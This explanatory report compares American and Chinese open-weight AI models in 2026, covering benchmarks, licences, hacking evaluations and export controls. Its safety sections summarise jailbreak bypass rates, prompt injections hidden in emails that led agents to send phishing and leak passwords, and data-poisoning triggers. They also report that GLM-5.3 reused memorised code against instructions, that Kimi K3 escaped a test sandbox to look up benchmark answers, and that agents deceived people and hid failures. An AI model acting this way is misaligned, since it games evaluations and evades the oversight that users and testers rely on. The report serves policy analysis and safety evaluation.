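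The other reason is safety. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) treats this as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases. Models have since become far more capable, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that each stronger closed model will prompt new warnings that an open version must never exist, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos did.

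Revenue and safety both favour keeping a model closed, so outsiders can't easily tell which matters more to a company. Meta once had little revenue from models to protect, but now it also holds models back. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in October that it generally doesn't release its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Zuckerberg, however, had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

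### The campaign for American open models

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which said the country needed "leading open models founded on American values". It proposed giving startups and academics better access to computing power, partly by building on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that shares computers, data and models with researchers. The plan left the decision to publish weights to each developer and didn't fund the training of an open model. OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later but had announced the project in March, so the plan can't have prompted it.

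Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025. According to his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), the project argues that the United States needs to invest in open models to support basic research in the face of Chinese competition. The project called for, but did not fund, an American lab with more than 10,000 leading AI chips to train open models. Its most visible product is the data on downloads and derivatives that Lambert and Brand publish, which gave the campaign figures to cite.

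The same month, the National Science Foundation awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI, the maker of Olmo, to build fully open models for scientific research over five years. Nvidia contributed another $77 million. The total is large for academic computer science but small for building a leading model. The American startup Reflection spends about as much every month renting computing power from SpaceX, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

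Companies have therefore paid for nearly all of the American recovery, and each of them has its own reasons for publishing weights.

### Google and Nvidia

Google released Gemma 4 in the spring of 2026. Its largest version has 31 billion parameters, small enough to run on a powerful personal computer. Lambert notes that the licences of the first three Gemma generations restricted what people could do with the models and let Google limit their use remotely. Gemma 4 has an Apache 2.0 licence, and Interconnects called it "a wild success". Google risks little by releasing such a model, because a customer who needs the best results will still pay for Gemini.

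Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it benefits when more organisations run their own models. Its Nemotron 3 line includes Super, with 120 billion parameters, and Ultra, with 550 billion. Amazon, which offers Ultra on its cloud, said it ran five times faster and cut the cost of agentic work by up to 30%. But Ultra is weak at agentic work by the standards of late 2026. It scored 3% on the independent leaderboard for AutomationBench-AA, the test of office workflows, while four newer American open models scored between 46% and 70%.

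On 1 December, Nvidia announced that its next-generation open model, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027 with up to five times the throughput, according to *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026). Nvidia is developing the series with companies including France's Mistral and the American firms Databricks and Perplexity. At the launch, Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, said that open models were essential to American leadership. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) gives a more commercial reason for the timing. The price of renting AI chips in Asian data centres had fallen after the United States closed routes for smuggling chips to China, and Nvidia wanted customers to run models on their own hardware.

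### Three releases in three weeks

The strongest American open models before Ergo came out in October and early November:

| Released | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| 16 October | Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 501 billion | 23 billion |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 17 billion |

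Meta had begun its return to open weights in August with Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the formerly closed Muse Spark 1.2. Meta gave it extra safety training for the open release. By the time of that release, Meta had newer closed models, including Muse Wonder, launched a few days earlier. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) placed Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

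He expected the licence to be the main obstacle to using the model. Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to deploy it, products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. DeepSeek's models come under the MIT License and most of Alibaba's open ones under Apache 2.0, which can make them a simpler choice for a startup's lawyers.

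Reflection, founded by former DeepMind researchers, presents itself as America's answer to DeepSeek. Nvidia put about $800 million into Reflection's $2 billion funding round in 2025, according to Particle News. Reflection publishes its models' weights but keeps its data and training methods private, and it wants to earn money from businesses and governments that care where a model comes from. It announced its Beam model on 5 October, but Meta published the weights of a stronger model the day before Beam's became available. Beam entered the Artificial Analysis ranking tenth among open models.

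Beam is a modest result for Reflection, which pays roughly $150 million a month for computing power. Z.ai's entire research budget in the first half of 2026 came to about $53 million a month, and its GLM-5.3 is well ahead of Beam. Much of Reflection's spending may be for models it hasn't released yet, but the comparison suggests that money and chips alone won't close the gap.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July. The company sells Tinker, a service for training models further, so an open model gives its customers something to customise. Axios cautioned that Thinking Machines may not publish the weights of everything it makes. In November the company released Inkling 2 Small, which was better at coding than Muse Spark Open despite having less than half as many active parameters.

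On 17 October, Lambert wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half. He noted that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one. His estimate was out of date six days later, when Moonshot launched the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Amazon's Ergo

Few people expected Amazon to become the next American leader in open models. Its earlier Nova models were closed, and in July it shut its AGI lab and laid off staff. But according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026), a separate team, Amazon Frontier Model Research, had been working since about January under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president. The team released its first model, Ergo, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and reads and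 writes only text. Anyone can download it under Amazon's own licence, which Florian Brand, in Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026), described as one of the increasingly common revenue-sharing licences.

Amazon compared the models on seven coding tests. The first three consist of private tasks from its own businesses. The scores are out of 100, and nearly all come from Amazon's own runs:

| Test | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small | Muse Spark Open | Beam 1.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
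|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (private) | 65.4 | 51.3 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Very long tasks (private) | 20.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Code quality (private) | 32.1 | 26.6 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
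| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |

Ergo beat the other American open models on every test. It also beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three private tests, but those may favour Amazon's own model. Ergo beat Kimi on only one of the four public tests, by about two points. Open models still have far to go on very long tasks, since Opus 5.5 completed almost three times as many of them as Ergo.

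Independent tests rank Ergo as the best American open model for agentic work, but not ahead of Kimi. Lambert reported that Ergo scored about 38 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, seven points above Inkling 2 Small and eight below Kimi K3.1 Pro. On AA-Briefcase, the test in which models produce business documents, an outside leaderboard rated Ergo at 1,615 and Kimi at 1,672. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Kimi's work would win about 58% of direct comparisons. EconoTimes reported that Ergo ranked only 32nd among all models, open and closed, on the Agent Arena Index.

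Ergo trailed some other American models in Amazon's run of GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. It scored 86.2, slightly below Muse Spark Open and two points below Inkling 2 Small.

Like Alibaba, Amazon can use a good open model to attract customers to its cloud. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a strong open model and worried about depending on China in the long run. Amazon optimised Ergo for the AI chips it designs. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easy the model would initially be to run elsewhere. If that proves difficult, many customers will use Ergo on Amazon's cloud even though they could legally download it.

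### Europe and the Emirates

A company that only wants to avoid Chinese models could also use one from Mistral, the main European open developer since its first 7-billion-parameter model in September 2023. Mistral announced Large 4 in mid-October and published the weights later that month. The model is about the size of Ergo and scored higher than Muse Spark Open on all seven of Amazon's coding tests, although Ergo and Inkling 2 Small did better on DeepSWE.

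K2 Horizon, made by the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, matched the larger Beam 1.0 on the Artificial Analysis index in November. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Switzerland has been more open. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

### Where American models are ahead

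American developers publish more of what goes into their models. Olmo is fully open, and Nvidia releases much of Nemotron's training data. Researchers can use such data to check whether a model was trained on a test question, or to find which examples taught it a skill. They can't do either with Kimi or Qwen. But this advantage disappears among the strongest models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August, and none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Ergo and Beam keep their data private too.

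Speed is Amazon's main selling point. On the private software engineering tasks, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41, while Kimi K3.1 Pro took 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58. Because Ergo also solved more of the tasks, the difference in cost per solved task is larger:

Ergo: $1.41 / 0.654 ≈ $2.16

Kimi K3.1 Pro: $1.58 / 0.586 ≈ $2.70

Based on token prices alone, the saving should be even bigger. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. At those prices, the earlier example of 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $13, compared with $30 for Kimi. Since the actual cost per task was only 11% lower, Ergo probably used many more tokens, although discounts for repeated input could explain part of the difference.

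Ergo's speed also comes partly from Amazon's hardware. The standard service produces more than 400 tokens a second, and a version on a new chip, in limited preview, reaches 2,200, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). DeSantis said that Amazon would adapt other models to the same chip. If those include Chinese models, part of the speed advantage will belong to Amazon's cloud rather than to Ergo.

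Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) emphasised a different kind of convenience, running a large model at home. Two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. At eight bits per parameter, the active weights fill 42 gigabytes, and each computer can read 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the two work one after the other, they can produce at most

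1,200 / 42 ≈ 29 tokens per second

That is fast enough for a person to read along but slow for an agent. Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't fit on these computers even at four bits per parameter. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would fit, and with 16 billion active parameters it could run faster, so Meta's advantage here is only over the largest Chinese models.

American and Chinese models small enough to run on a laptop are about level. Inkling 2 Mini has caught up with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, and Gemma 4, Glimmer and gpt-oss-20b give American developers alternatives under permissive licences.

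### Does the United States need the best open model?

People who want the United States to lead in open models worry most about research. Academics who study how AI works need models they can inspect and retrain, and most now choose Chinese ones. Lambert argues that the United States is losing influence among scientists because its best models are closed. Students learn on Chinese models, and the companies that make those models can most easily adopt improvements to them. Lambert helped build Olmo, so he has a stake in this argument, but the data on research papers support his account of which models researchers use.

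Relying on a foreign supplier is also risky, because Chinese companies could stop publishing weights if their government forbids it or they need the revenue. Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open labs would be the first to run into funding problems, perhaps before the end of the year, but Moonshot has raised more money since then. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a company that had already downloaded Kimi could keep using it. It would lose only later versions, but that matters a good deal because a model can be out of date within months.

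Another argument for open models is that they limit the power of a few companies. If the best models are available only through the APIs of three or four companies, those companies decide who may use them, at what price and for what. It is less clear that open models have to be American to limit this control. Someone who worries about power concentrated in San Francisco companies might be content with open models from Hangzhou or Paris.

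Those who disagree point out that closed American models are the most capable and earn most of the money, which pays for the next generation. Open developers have yet to show that they can cover their costs. Closed models also handle the most valuable work, and American companies can host Chinese open models for the rest without sending data to China. Open releases also help competitors. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a method that Nvidia published, and Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, according to Kitson. Wang welcomes this because he wants the centre of open AI to remain in the United States, but a supporter of export controls would more likely see it as free help for a competitor.

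The two sides disagree partly about what open models are for. Leading in closed models is enough if the aim is to have the most capable AI and the revenue it brings. It does little for a university that needs to retrain a model, or for a bank or government agency that wants to run one on its own computers and won't accept Chinese weights. These users need an American or allied model, but it doesn't have to be the best. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, so a model slightly behind Kimi could still win much of the market. Interconnects expects American models to begin slowly regaining their share of use in early 2027.

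By December 2026, Amazon, Meta and Thinking Machines had released open-weight models without government funding. Their commercial reasons for doing so could change, as Meta's did between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. None of them has a commercial reason to publish its training data, so public research money would do more good if spent on fully open models like Olmo, whose training data is public, than on another attempt to beat Kimi.

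## Misuse, safeguards and censorship in downloadable models

A company that sells access to a closed model can look for signs of misuse, screen requests with separate filters, ban customers and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do these things only on its own service. People who run their own copies can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The British government's AI Security Institute warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that releasing a model with dangerous abilities therefore creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse.

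Closed models aren't secure either. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But xAI and Google can patch their models for every customer at once, while Z.ai can't patch copies of GLM that people have already downloaded.

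Some people already misuse open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. With language models, the main concern is hacking. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. The posts show that hackers are interested, but they don't show that any attacks succeeded.

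### Hacking ability

AISI measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest usually need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

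The gap was larger on long attacks. In a simulation called The Last Ones, a model has to break into a company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, even if it knows enough about hacking.

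Kimi K3 went further in July, reaching step 17 on average in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore suggests that K3 could attack a small, badly protected network by itself once someone had given it a way in, but it is little evidence of how K3 would do against a well-defended one.

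Another test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing the program to running any code it likes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these results, in per cent, along with those from a set of difficult hacking puzzles:

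| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38 | 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 39 |

CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters switched off, so the scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. In the joint test two weeks later, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

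### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

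The security firm Irregular found a much larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's attacks have many steps that depend on one another, so its results fit AISI's finding that open models trail further on long attacks than on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra is also newer and stronger than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

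Estimates of the lag also differ. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models, while Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind. If both count from the launch in August, CAISI's figure makes GLM-5.3 roughly equal to the leading American models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and Epoch's makes it equal to those from before Mythos. Anthropic's near-tie result fits CAISI's estimate better. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about free models, but the result also makes its own model look less exceptional.

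Some hacking scores may overstate what models can do with unfamiliar software. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined. An attacker targeting a company's private code wouldn't have this advantage. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

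### Biology

The evidence on biology is weaker. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The biology tasks had both peaceful and harmful uses, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones.

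CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives useless instructions would appear as dangerous as one that gives useful ones. Neither evaluation shows that a beginner could make a weapon with GLM-5.2's help.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. Some of these safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, work only when the company hosts the model. By 2026, the best open models had reached the general capability of closed models from 2025. If their knowledge of biology has kept pace, people can now download models that would have raised the same concern at those companies.

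### Refusals and hijacked agents

How often GLM-5.2 refuses depends heavily on how someone asks. CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to develop attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. GLM-5.2 also never refused SaferAI's hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

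Security workers also develop attacks, to test their own systems. A model that refuses all such work is less useful to them, so the lack of refusals isn't simply negligence. The developer of a closed service can partly solve this problem by checking who its customers are. A developer that has published its model's weights has to rely on refusals, which users can remove.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, it reported that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American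 models.

For a well-intentioned company, a greater worry is that an outsider will hijack its AI agent. An email or document can contain hidden instructions, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

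GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded when CAISI hid them in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. The improvement shows that Chinese and open-weight models aren't inherently vulnerable to hijacking. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the agency has since reported results that favour a Chinese model, which makes its criticism more credible.

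### Political answers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that threatens state power or national unity. According to Graham Webster of Stanford University, quoted by The Next Web, Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese company can therefore follow the content rules and still publish a model that helps with attacks.

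The political restrictions affect foreign users too. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and measured the average share of party talking points that the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for DeepSeek's R1 update, but 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A company that serves Chinese-speaking customers therefore has more reason to worry than one that works in English.

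Downloading a model avoids any filters in the developer's own app, but any censorship trained into the weights remains. Developers have a practical reason to train political caution into the weights, since they use the same model for their Chinese customers. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting Claude's replies to politically sensitive questions, which, if true, would be consistent with this kind of training. CAISI's published results compare different models and languages, but they don't compare a downloaded model with the same model in the developer's app, so they don't show how much the app's filters add. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to answer differently, which a customer of the app can't do.

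### Hidden flaws

Some buyers fear that a Chinese model contains a deliberate flaw, such as a phrase that makes it write insecure code or leak data. Researchers have shown that such triggers are possible. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it sees a particular prompt, whatever its size, according to research cited by Bengio and colleagues. If each document had 1,000 tokens, they would make up

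250 × 1,000 / (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1 / 120,000,000

of the 30 trillion tokens in Kimi K2.5's training data. A developer could easily miss such a small amount, so an outsider could plant a trigger without the developer's knowledge. American models face the same risk.

CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models mention no planted trigger, but its tests weren't designed to look for one. A tester would have to try the right phrase, which is hard to find even with the weights because nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from billions of numbers. A deliberate flaw in a major Chinese model is therefore possible but unproven. A buyer can limit any damage by checking the code a model writes and restricting what its agents can access.

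Testers have found plenty of open misbehaviour, however. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and used the code to reach correct answers. Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). By September, Reuters had found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. American models also cheat on tests, so these cases are better evidence of a general problem with AI agents than of Chinese sabotage.

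### What Chinese developers do before release

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want the release to push the limits of what freely available models could do. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of attacks on real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
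| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also put it behind DeepSeek's model, which the uncut version would have beaten, so Moonshot met its aim, by its own figures. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the cuts probably did not remove any hacking knowledge K3 already had.

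All these figures come from Moonshot. The British and American tests in July covered only the older K3, so they can't confirm the effect. Outsiders can test the released K3.1 Pro, but they would also need the uncut version to measure what the cuts achieved.

Research gives some reason to expect that filtering harmful material out of training data will have a limited effect. Bengio and colleagues found that filtering shows promise, especially against complex abilities such as helping to develop weapons. But developers can't easily find all the harmful material in such large datasets. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which many customers choose Kimi for.

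Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. One observer quoted by Baptista and Chen believed no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

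The delay gave Z.ai's security partners time to examine the model, but Z.ai could restrict users only while it controlled access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking skills, and keep that requirement in place. Anthropic's later results suggest that two weeks of work didn't produce strong refusals either.

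These measures applied to a single release, as did MiniMax's decision to hold back M4's weights for safety tests. A safety framework goes further by setting out in advance which tests a developer will run and what it will do as its models become more dangerous. At least 12 companies had published one by November 2025, but Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2. Without one, outsiders can't tell what test result, if any, would have made Z.ai keep GLM-5.3's weights private.

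### Benefits for researchers and defenders

Open weights benefit safety as well as privacy and independence from suppliers. Researchers can study what happens inside a model, which they can't do through an API, and AISI's Model Transparency team depends on this access for some of its work.

Open weights also make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, CAISI and AISI could run only a small selection of tests because of how the company hosted the model. Anyone can repeat an evaluation of a downloaded model, even after the developer stops offering it.

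Defenders use these models too. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a leading commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

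Low prices also help both defenders and attackers. At advertised prices, an AISI network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small company could afford to test its own network every day with V4 Pro, but a criminal could use it to try thousands of networks for the price of a hundred attempts with Opus. Whether cheap models do more good than harm depends largely on whether defenders can fix vulnerabilities as quickly as attackers can exploit them.

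Papadatos argues that nobody should publish dangerous capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a less absolute rule, in which a model's assessed risk determines how openly its developer releases it. Most models could still be open under this rule. The hard cases would be models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose programming skills are useful to customers but dangerous in the hands of hackers.

### Warning time for defenders

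The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model becomes capable of a new kind of attack, its developer can initially limit access to trusted organisations. Those organisations can then look for flaws before attackers have an open model that can find the same ones.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. By Anthropic's measurements, attackers then had a model almost as good as Mythos at building attacks, with safeguards they could easily bypass.

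The warning time may be shorter than the measured lag. Defenders without access to the best closed models can't use that time to search for flaws themselves and have to wait for software companies to send fixes. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws early therefore helps only if software companies can deliver the fixes before attackers have time to study them.

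## How Beijing and Washington may restrict these models

As of early December 2026, Chinese companies could still publish their models' weights, and American companies could still download them. But China had drafted export controls that would cover its largest models, and the United States had banned one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from its civilian agencies. Other restrictions had only been discussed.

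| Government | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Limits on foreign access to top models | Discussed with companies since June |
| China | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft of 16 October |
| China | Advance registration of some technology transfers | In force since 16 October |
| United States | Licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's top models | In force from 12 June, lifted after about three weeks |
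| United States | Bans or labels for models by country of origin | Discussed in July |
| United States | Ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | In force, public since 19 October |

### Consultations in Beijing

In June, officials led by China's Commerce Ministry began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. They consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, among others. Reuters revealed the talks in July. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), which summarised the Reuters report, the officials discussed both open-weight and closed models, and considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. Any limits might apply only to future models, and might never take effect.

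FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank that favours tighter chip controls on China, describes the options as simple licensing for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones. A Chinese legal scholar had already proposed something similar. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented three tiers at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation:

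| Open-source technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and export controls |
| Core technology that affects national security | Normally no open release, or only within a strictly controlled scope |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the rule on computer flaws would cover every strong coding model, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

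In mid-July, soon after Reuters' report, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at the Shanghai conference. There, 29 countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries gain access to AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, with models in place of loans. A tiered scheme would let Beijing keep most of its promise to share AI, because the models most developing countries can afford to run are well below the top tier.

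Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights serve Beijing's idea of security. A Chinese bank, ministry or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off its access. This explains why Beijing wants weights available in China, but it is a weaker reason for letting foreigners download them, since a developer could supply Chinese institutions privately.

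An engineer at Z.ai said that publishing these models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale, and that the United States has the computing power but already has better models. But the British tests showed that renting a model for a simulated attack is cheap, so an attacker doesn't need a large computing cluster to do harm.

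### The October draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through APIs, websites and apps. The controls also exclude technology that is already public.

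The most specific account of the limits comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the account listed three thresholds for large models:

- more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute
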